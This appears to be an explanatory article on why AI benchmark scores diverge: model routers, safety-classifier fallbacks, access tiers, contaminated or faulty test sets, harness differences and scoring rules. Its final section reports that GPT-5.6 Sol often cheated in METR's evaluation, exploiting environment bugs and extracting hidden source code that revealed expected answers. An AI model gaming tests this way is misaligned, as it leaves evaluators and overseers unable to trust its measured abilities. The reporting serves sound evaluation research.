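A router can save money by sending easy requests to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users disliked it, as Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). In December, OpenAI stopped switching automatically to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheap plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes GPT-5.2 Instant as the fastest and cheapest model in its series.

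The default changed again in May 2026, to GPT-5.5 Instant, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports. A researcher who tested the free version of ChatGPT in November 2025, January 2026 and June 2026 would have tested a router in November and a different single model on each of the later dates. OpenAI disclosed the December change in its release notes, but researchers can't tell from release notes which model produced a particular reply.

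Safety routing depends on the subject of a request. Anthropic screens requests for Fable 5 with *classifiers*, software that sorts text into categories. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answers flagged requests. Through the API, a flagged request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with such classifiers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5.

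Anthropic discloses these switches, though not always where an evaluator would look. The API labels a blocked request as a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, it also marks any answer from the fallback model. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered.

Some companies route requests to balance server load or cut costs. Customers are least likely to find out when the request goes through a *gateway*, a service that sells access to several developers' models through one endpoint. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, distinguish between *substitution*, where the gateway replaces the advertised model on every request, and *dilution*, where it does so on only some of them. They cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of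 endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 behaved like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A gateway may serve the wrong model because of a mistake in its settings, but one that swaps models to save money has a reason to hide it. The model name in the reply doesn't prove which model answered, because the gateway can put any name there. Auditors can sometimes use the replies to estimate what share of requests went to a different model.

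Providers also use routing to run experiments. In an A/B test, the provider randomly gives some users one version and the rest another, then compares the results. Users who knew which version they had might behave differently, so the provider has a reason not to tell them. A gradual launch also gives people different versions under one name, but providers often announce who will get the new version first. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its more personalised ChatGPT would go first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web.

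### The expected score of a mixture

When more than one model answers a benchmark's questions, the expected score is an average over items and models. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that model $j$ answers item $i$, and $p_{ij}$ the probability that its answer is right. For a benchmark of $n$ items:

$$E[S] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} q_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

An item that no model answers adds nothing to the sum, so the formula also covers blocked requests.

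Suppose that the requested model answers 85% of questions correctly and the fallback model 65%, and that a classifier diverts 30% of the items. The same run can then produce three different scores:

| What the evaluator does with diverted items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the fallback model's answers | 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 65 | 79% |
| Counts them as wrong | 0.7 × 85 | 59.5% |
| Drops them from the test | (0.7 × 85) / 0.7 | 85% |

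The 79% figure reflects the performance users get with the fallback switched on, and the 59.5% figure reflects what they get without it. The 85% figure is an estimate of what the requested model could do if nothing blocked it.

This example assumes that the diverted items are no harder than the others for either model. If they are harder, dropping them inflates the requested model's score, as it probably did for o3 on ARC-AGI-1. A requested model that would score 70% on the diverted items and 91.4% on the rest would still average 85% over the whole test, but an evaluator who dropped the diverted items would report 91.4%.

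Even without an assumption about difficulty, the run sets limits on the requested model's score. The model earned 59.5 points on the items it answered. It might have got anywhere from none to all of the diverted 30% right, so its score on the whole test would be between 59.5% and 89.5%, apart from chance variation. Counting diverted items as wrong therefore gives the lower limit, and adding the diverted share to that score gives the upper limit.

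When a router assigns questions by difficulty, the share of traffic each model receives is not enough to predict the score. For example, in a test where half the questions are easy and half are hard, a fast model and a reasoning model might both get 95% of the easy ones right, while on the hard ones the fast model scores 25% and the reasoning model 65%. Overall, the fast model would score 60% and the reasoning model 80%. A router that sent a random half of the questions to each model would score 70% on average. A router that sent exactly the hard half to the reasoning model would also split the questions equally, but it would score 80%, the same as using the reasoning model for everything.

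The formula gives an average that may not match any single user's results. If an A/B test gives the 65% model to 30% of accounts, the average over all accounts is again 79%, but an evaluator with one account will measure about 85% or 65%. Repeating the test from the same account will not reveal the other model. With five independently assigned accounts, the evaluator would have an 83% chance of seeing both models.

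### How a blocked request becomes a wrong answer

An evaluator can unintentionally count blocked items as wrong. When the classifiers decline a request for Fable 5, the API returns a successful response marked as a refusal, not an error, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the response contains no text. A harness that retries only errors would mark the item wrong. In the earlier example, the evaluator would report 59.5% and might not notice that 30% of the questions never reached the model.

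Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can have Anthropic's API retry blocked requests on another model, and it records which model wrote each reply. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, this option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure, and for batch requests, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning. An evaluator who used the same Inspect settings on two platforms could therefore get 79% on Anthropic's API and 59.5% on Amazon Bedrock, even if both ran the same weights.

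Models also refuse some requests because their developers trained them to. Anthropic's API labels these refusals the same way as classifier blocks, but a separate field identifies the classifier if one was responsible. An evaluator making a claim about the model's weights should separate the two, because only the trained refusals come from those weights. Dropping every refusal from the average would also remove some of the model's own behaviour.

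### Few diversions in ordinary traffic, many on a science test

Independent evaluators handled blocked items differently when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, counted the fallback model's answers. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, also reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. ARC Prize did not run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days, and ARC Prize would not expose its private questions.

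Anthropic said that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varied by benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) found fallback in about 8% of tasks across its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. The rate was 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office work that Artificial Analysis also runs, and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

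| Set of requests | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, according to Anthropic | Under 5% of sessions |
| GDPval-AA | 2% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks |
| GPQA-Diamond, run by Vals AI | 38–44% of questions (calculated below) |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

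The two GPQA-Diamond scores that Vals AI published imply that between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions were diverted to Opus 4.8, assuming both scores come from the same replies. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback answers and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The 37.62-point difference comes from diverted questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so at least 37.6% of the test was diverted. Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% of the test correctly, so at most 44.4% was diverted. This range is plausible for a benchmark of biology, chemistry and physics questions, since the classifiers cover two of those subjects.

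Within these limits, Opus 4.8 correctly answered at least 85% of the questions routed to it, and Fable 5 at least 89% of those it answered itself. Neither published score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science alone. The lower score mainly reflects how often the classifiers intervened, and about two-fifths of the points in the higher score came from Opus 4.8's answers.

Diversions are common on a science test and rare in ordinary use because far more of the test's questions are on topics the classifiers flag. Suppose 4% of ordinary sessions concern biology or computer security and the classifiers flag everything on those topics. Then 4% of ordinary sessions are diverted, compared with 100% of questions on a benchmark that covers only those topics. With the two models from the earlier example, diverting 4% of items lowers the score from 85% to 84.2%, while diverting all of them lowers it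 to 65%, the fallback model's own score. Judging by Vals AI's refusal rate, a biology or cybersecurity benchmark run on Fable 5 with fallback appears to be almost entirely a test of Opus 4.8.

The units in the table also differ. A session can contain dozens of messages, and a task may be a single question or hours of agent work. The share of text that the fallback model wrote is another measure, and it may be lower than the share of tasks if that model's answers are shorter.

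How diverted items were scored mattered much less on other tests. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 at about 46%. If Opus 4.8 also got about 46% of the diverted questions right, it added about 4 points to Fable 5's score. Fable 5 would score about 49% if those questions were counted as wrong and about 54% if they were dropped, still ahead of Opus 4.8 in both cases.

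Agents' Last Exam allows a rough check on whether diverted tasks are harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks and 23.8% of those that Fable 5 completed alone. If the classifiers diverted 35% of tasks, GPT-5.5 passed about 24.4% of the diverted ones, so they were no harder for it than the rest. Other evaluators can run the same check with any model that attempted every task.

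Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. Weighting these rates 65:35 gives 21.0%, but the published combined rate is 22.0%, so the evaluators may have grouped or weighted the tasks differently. The product also switched to Opus 4.8 partway through some tasks. The mixture formula applies only when one model answers each item, so evaluators need a separate category for tasks that two models worked on.

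*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that Anthropic's safety measures have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. This is nearly true for biology and cybersecurity, at least for evaluators without special access, but too strong for office work, where the classifiers rarely intervened and the score mostly reflects Fable 5's performance. The article also points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

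### "Max with fallback" on a leaderboard

Artificial Analysis lists one leaderboard entry as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". "Max" is the highest reasoning effort setting, and "with fallback" means that another Claude model could answer requests that Opus 5.5's classifiers declined. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 among the permitted fallback models for Opus 5.5. The entry's results therefore describe a system of at least two models and the classifiers.

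According to its published methodology, Artificial Analysis calculates version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index by averaging nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. On most of the tests, only a model's first attempt at an item counts, although many tests repeat the items several times. The company retries failed API requests up to 30 times and doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. It warns that a question blocked by every available API may lower a score, but considers this effect immaterial. With fallback on, a blocked question goes to a second model, whose answer counts towards the first model's score.

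For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) used Anthropic's "default" fallback, which sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens, which suggests the score mostly reflects Fable 5.1's own output, though the fallback share could be quite different in the science category. The 4% figure can't be compared with the 8% for Fable 5 because the latter is a share of tasks, not tokens.

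Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* defines "default" as the models Anthropic recommends, so it also works like an alias, and the company can change the fallback model without changing the label. An evaluator can avoid this by naming a particular model in the request, as an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows. The fallback model may still decline some requests, since Opus 5 has its own classifiers.

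A fallback model may have answered some prompts even if the label doesn't mention "fallback". Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) labels its entry "Claude Opus 5 (max)" and mentions only in a note among the model details that Opus 4.8 was available as a fallback. Other entries include the setting in the label, such as "Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback)" on Artificial Analysis' page comparing that model's effort levels. A label without "fallback" can therefore describe the same kind of test as a label with it.

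Fallback can complicate comparisons between models from the same developer. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 61 on the Index and Fable 5 scored 60, which Artificial Analysis called effectively tied. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from The Batch, reports that Opus 5 addressed users' complaints about Fable 5's frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions. If Opus 5 diverted fewer questions, its classifiers may have given it an advantage over Fable 5, and the scores alone don't show whether it did better because of the model or because of a more lenient filter.

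The share of diverted questions also depends on which tests are in the Index. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis removed GPQA-Diamond, one of the tests on which Fable 5 most often fell back to Opus 4.8. Version 5.0 then added Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks, including 19 in the life sciences. The biology classifiers might flag those 19, which make up about 4% of the Index's weight. Two entries with the same fallback label but different Index versions could therefore contain quite different proportions of fallback answers.

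These scores are useful to developers who plan to use the same fallback, because they describe the performance those developers will get. In the terms that Zhu and colleagues use for agents, the fallback lies inside the candidate boundary. To support a claim about Opus 5.5's weights, the evaluator would also have to publish the share of items diverted to the fallback on each test and the score on the remaining items.

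### Tests with safeguards on and off

A developer can also offer the same model to different users with different safeguards. Each set of permissions and safeguards is an *access tier*. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, according to Artificial Analysis, but only Fable 5 has the classifiers. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so independent evaluators could not test it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a similar pair.

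Tests of dangerous abilities often use an access tier that the public can't reach. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with safeguards switched off, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A failed request to the public version therefore reveals something about OpenAI's safeguards but very little about Astra's ability. UK AISI's results also do not show that an ordinary subscriber could get the same help.

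| Claim | Test that can support it |
|---|---|
| The model is able to do a dangerous task | Safeguards off, with suitable tools and enough attempts |
| A member of the public can get it to do the task | The public version with safeguards on, including attempts to get round them |
| Someone could do the task if the safeguards failed | Safeguards off, with the tools and skills that such a person would have |

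The mixture formula shows how these claims fit together. Let $b$ be the chance that a user gets a request past the safeguards, $C$ the success rate of the unrestricted model and $F$ the success rate of whatever answers blocked requests. The user's chance of success on one attempt is:

$$P = bC + (1-b)F$$

Suppose the unrestricted model succeeds 30% of the time, the fallback model succeeds 5% of the time, and one request in ten gets past the safeguards. The user then succeeds 7.5% of the time. A test with the safeguards off measures only the 30% rate. A test that sends ordinary benchmark questions to the public version may measure only the 5% rate, if the classifiers block every question and the fallback model answers instead. Neither test measures the share of requests that get past the safeguards, which depends on how hard people try to get round them.

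$F$ is easy to overlook. If the provider diverts dangerous requests to the fallback model instead of refusing them, the user still gets an answer. A safety case for the public version therefore has to cover the fallback model's abilities as well as the classifiers' accuracy.

A safeguard can be much easier to get past with repeated attempts than a single attempt suggests. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 88%. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks one wording will often block similar ones, and the provider may suspend the account. Evaluators need to report how many attempts the testers made and how long they worked, since "the model refused" could describe one plain question or weeks of expert effort.

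The safeguards-off result is more relevant if the weights are stolen, because the thief can run the model without the provider's classifiers. It also helps developers decide how strong the safeguards need to be. If the unrestricted model can't do the dangerous task even with good tools and many attempts, a classifier failure matters much less. The model's failure on a quick test offers little such reassurance.

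"Safeguards off" can mean that the developer switched off only its classifiers, leaving any refusals learned in training in place, or that it supplied a different version of the model, trained to refuse less. A pre-release model may also differ from the one the developer eventually sells, as happened with o3. To apply a safeguards-off result to the public model, a reader needs to know which safeguards the developer removed and whether both tiers used the same checkpoint.

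## Test data, harnesses and scoring rules

Even when a single model answers every request, its score depends on which questions the evaluators ask, what tools and memory they give it, how many attempts they allow and what they count as a right answer. Two results for the same benchmark can differ in all of these.

### One benchmark name, several sets of questions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems drawn from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the project's code, and the harness then runs the project's own tests on the result. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of technical problems with the test environments. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists 489 problems for Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all 500 for Anthropic's later models, and 484 for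 Epoch AI's own evaluations. The problems Epoch AI omits typically have tests that need network access or require incompatible software versions.

In theory, leaving out 23 problems could change a score by several points. A model that solves 334 of the 477 problems scores 70%. On all 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed every missing problem and 71.4% if it solved them all. The real effect is probably much smaller. When Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard without the 16 problems Epoch excludes, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. The missing problems could change which of two models ranks higher if they are half a point apart, but are unlikely to explain a five-point gap.

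Corrections to the questions can matter more. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI removed 7 of the 50 problems and corrected 12. If correct answers to those 19 problems could not have earned credit, a perfect mathematician would have scored at most 62% on the old version of Tier 4.

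Epoch AI also tested a selection of older models on the new version, so readers have bridge runs for comparing the two versions. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Comparing an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second therefore overestimates the progress between them.

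In January 2026, Epoch AI made a smaller correction after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grading software for one problem was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers it had saved. The other problem's question was wrong, so Epoch AI had to run the corrected question on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Evaluators can't rerun a question on a model that its provider has retired.

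### Training on the test

A developer may train a model on a benchmark's questions, either deliberately or because the training data include web pages that contain them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It scores 100% on the memorised fifth and 60% on the rest, or 68% overall. An equally capable model with no memorised answers scores 60%, and the 8-point gap looks like a difference in skill. The same gap can appear between two versions of one model if only the newer version's training data include the benchmark.

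SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because its problems and solutions are public. In February 2026 OpenAI gave contamination and faulty tests as its two reasons to stop using the benchmark. It had audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed. Some tests require a detail missing from the task description, such as the name of a helper function in the original programmer's solution (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026).

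Models still went on to score almost 100%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* in September 2026. If Vals AI ran all 500 problems, Opus 5 failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 with faulty tests. Memorising the original solutions would explain this, but the score does not prove contamination. Opus 5 may instead be good at guessing the naming habits of well-known projects, or somebody may have repaired the tests since the audit.

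OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. Developers also acknowledge the memorisation problem in their launch material. Ganhotra quotes a footnote from the Claude Opus 4.7 announcement in which Anthropic says its memorisation screens flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

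Evaluators can check for contamination more directly if a benchmark has both public and private tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, uses roughly 230 tasks, of which about 15% are public. It reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks, most models' results changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

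Almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts on four of the five tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Contamination would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR (2026) found no sign of memorised RE-Bench details in some simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect a horizon, and its findings seem to favour that explanation. Either way, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much larger on the full set than on the private tasks.

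### Prompts and scaffolds

The four harnesses that Epoch AI compared on GPQA-Diamond differ in the wording of the prompt and the default settings:

| Harness | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Answer format | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Yes | Not specified | None | 0 for API models |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | "Answer" and a letter on the last line | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
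| OpenAI's gpt-oss script | No | A letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | "Answer" and a letter on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The wording in simple-evals and openbench is nearly identical, except that only simple-evals includes an instruction to think step by step. The instruction matters for older models, which may otherwise answer at once. Reasoning models work through the problem without it, which probably helps explain why these settings made no significant difference to gpt-oss. However, the test was so short that an effect of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

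Scores on agent benchmarks depend much more on the software around the model. On SWE-bench Verified, switching only the scaffold changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Brand and Denain give earlier examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o's rose from 23% with the SWE-Agent scaffold to 33.2% with Agentless. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with Agentless, while Epoch AI got 33% with its own setup.

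SWE-Agent gives the model special tools, including a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that checks the code for errors. These tools help a model that uses them properly. Epoch AI borrowed them for its own runs, but some models often failed to call the tools at all, and they failed the problem whenever this happened. Developers also prepare their models for some scaffolds more than others.

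SWE-bench's website has a leaderboard for complete systems of any design and a separate "bash only" view for comparing language models. Epoch AI changed its scaffold, test environments and token limits together in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Because all three changed at once, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the scaffold alone. Epoch AI re-evaluated the key models and now leaves the older results out of its default chart. Readers can't compare scores from a saved copy of the earlier chart with those of models tested after the change.

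### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is, and scores more for needing fewer actions. In September 2026 ARC Prize published two very different results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The weights, the games and the scoring rule were the same, but it had run the model in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the Semi-Private games, with the cost of each run in thousands of dollars:

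| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Cost | Provider Adapter harness (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 26.1 | 98.6 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 37.3 | 98.4 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 40.7 | 99.9 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 48.1 | 98.4 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 38.2 | 98.0 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 49.8 | 96.7 | 23.5 |

The harnesses differ in what they keep between moves. The Standard harness keeps the notes the model writes but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses *compaction*, which shortens a long history so that the model can continue from it. In this harness, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

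OpenAI had argued for these features two months earlier, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its record of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

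ARC Prize defends the Standard score as a like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and must choose for itself what to write down. If each company could bring its own memory software, the ranking would partly compare that software. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Strands Agents, which makes an agent toolkit, says that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% in the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and needs independent confirmation. If the claim is right, a good harness can take both Opus 5 and Astra to the top of the scale, where the benchmark can no longer separate them.

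The argument for the 99.9% figure is that it reflects how people will use Astra. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and uses the two settings in both ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The Standard harness is the same for every model but may still handicap those that depend most on private reasoning. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their plans from one move to the next.

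The 62.7% score is better for ranking Astra against other companies' models, since ARC Prize has tested the others in the Standard harness. The 99.9% score is more useful to a developer who plans to build on OpenAI's API with both settings on. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the first score compares models under a reference setup and the second measures a complete system.

Neither argument justifies comparing one model's score from the first harness with another's from the second, but many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Sol's 38.3% isn't a valid baseline for the 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games, where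 Sol also scored higher in the official harness.

### Budgets, tools and repeated attempts

Evaluators also limit how much work a model may do. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests, a model that has used 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message, and the conversation ends at one million. A stricter limit can change a ranking if some models need more tokens than others.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. Human users take a median of about 1.6 hours per task. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and wrote about 224,000 tokens per task, while GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% with about 37,000. At that lower level of token use, GPT-5.5 was ahead of every Claude model, so a token limit of 40,000 would probably have reversed the order. More steps would not have helped GPT-5.5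 much, since it scored close to 14% with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

The same tasks can test different things depending on which tools the agent has. The main official results for OSWorld 2.0 typically come from agents that only operate the graphical interface, with clicks and keystrokes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also let its agent run shell commands, which can be a much quicker way to inspect or change files. The number of actions allowed per step may also matter. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks when it could send several tool calls at once and 13.9% when it could send only one, but the gap is fewer than five tasks and could be chance.

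A model with internet access may find the benchmark's answers online, so evaluators who allow web searches have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the bug report, because that part contains the human programmer's solution.

A published score can also come from more than one attempt at each question. *Pass@1* is the average success rate of a single attempt, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem and its attempts are independent:

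$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In a *majority vote*, the harness collects several answers and submits the most common one. The table shows a test of three questions with five attempts at each, where the right answer needs at least three votes to win:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 90% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Question B | 60% | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Question C | 20% | 67.2% | 5.8% |
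| Average | 56.7% | 88.7% | 57.7% |

The model's ability is the same in every column. Under pass@5, it gets credit for question C if even one of its five attempts happens to be correct, while under a majority vote the right answer to that question nearly always loses.

In practice, evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If $c$ of $n$ attempts were right, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one right answer is

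$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 3 correct answers in 10 attempts, the pass@5 estimate is $1 - 21/252$, or 91.7%, although the single-attempt success rate is 30%.

Pass@k is a realistic measure when someone can easily recognise a success, as a hacker can after breaking into a system. But a programmer who asks for a bug fix doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests to pick the best of five attempts. Brand and Denain therefore recommend watching the single-attempt score for coding. They also point out that some scaffolds generate several solutions internally before choosing one.

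Willison notes that one of GPT-6 Astra's launch figures was 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. If the attempts were independent, the single-attempt score could be as low as 70%, since a model that fails 30% of the time fails four times in a row only 0.8% of the time. It could also be much closer to 99.2% if the model solves nearly every problem consistently.

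Choosing the best of several complete runs can also raise a score. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on OSWorld 2.0 as the best of three runs. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three will be about 2.5 points above the average. If Google instead took the best attempt at each task, the advantage was probably larger.

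### Full and partial credit

Google's figure is also a partial score, which is far higher than the share of tasks an agent finishes. The OSWorld 2.0 harness checks an average of 27 conditions per task and gives each task a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out the two ways of combining these scores over $N$ tasks:

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

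An agent that fills in an entire expense claim but enters the wrong amount might get 0.9 towards the partial score and nothing towards the binary one. These are results from *OSWORLD 2.0* for the three models that could send several tool calls at once:

| Model | Binary (%) | Partial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |

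Opus 4.7 is clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on the binary score but 0.6 points behind on the partial score, a difference too small to show that GPT-5.5 was better. The two models made about equal progress, but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks. The binary score is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over a whole task, since an almost correct expense claim may still be sent back. The partial score is more useful for tracking weak models, nearly all of which would score close to zero on the binary score.

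Epoch AI charts the binary score, so a reader who compares its chart with Google's 69.2% would misjudge both. The task sets differ too. Google used the offline subset of the August 2026 release, as did *RSIAgent*, which reports 82 tasks instead of 108. One of the 82 had no valid score because the setup failed, and *RSIAgent* counted it as zero.

Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from one of the benchmark's co-authors, appears to exclude missing results from its scores. It gives Claude Opus 5 a binary score of 44.33% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 39.25%. If every task counts once, no whole number of tasks out of 108 gives either percentage, but 43 out of 97 and 42 out of 107 do. The leaderboard therefore seems to leave out 11 tasks for Opus 5 and 1 for Muse Spark 1.3. If the missing tasks counted as failures, as API errors did in Epoch AI's comparison of providers, the scores would be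 39.8% and 38.9%, and Opus 5's lead would shrink from 5 points to 1.

Some scoring depends on a second model. Judgements by a language model, such as whether an email suits its context, contribute 11.5% of the total OSWorld 2.0 score. *OSWORLD 2.0* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and to play the user who answers the agent's questions. *LongHorizon-Harness* used qwen3.7-plus for both roles and to run its agent. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this second model can affect scores considerably, and a model may judge its own work leniently.

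### One model with three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended even more on the scoring rule. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
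|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

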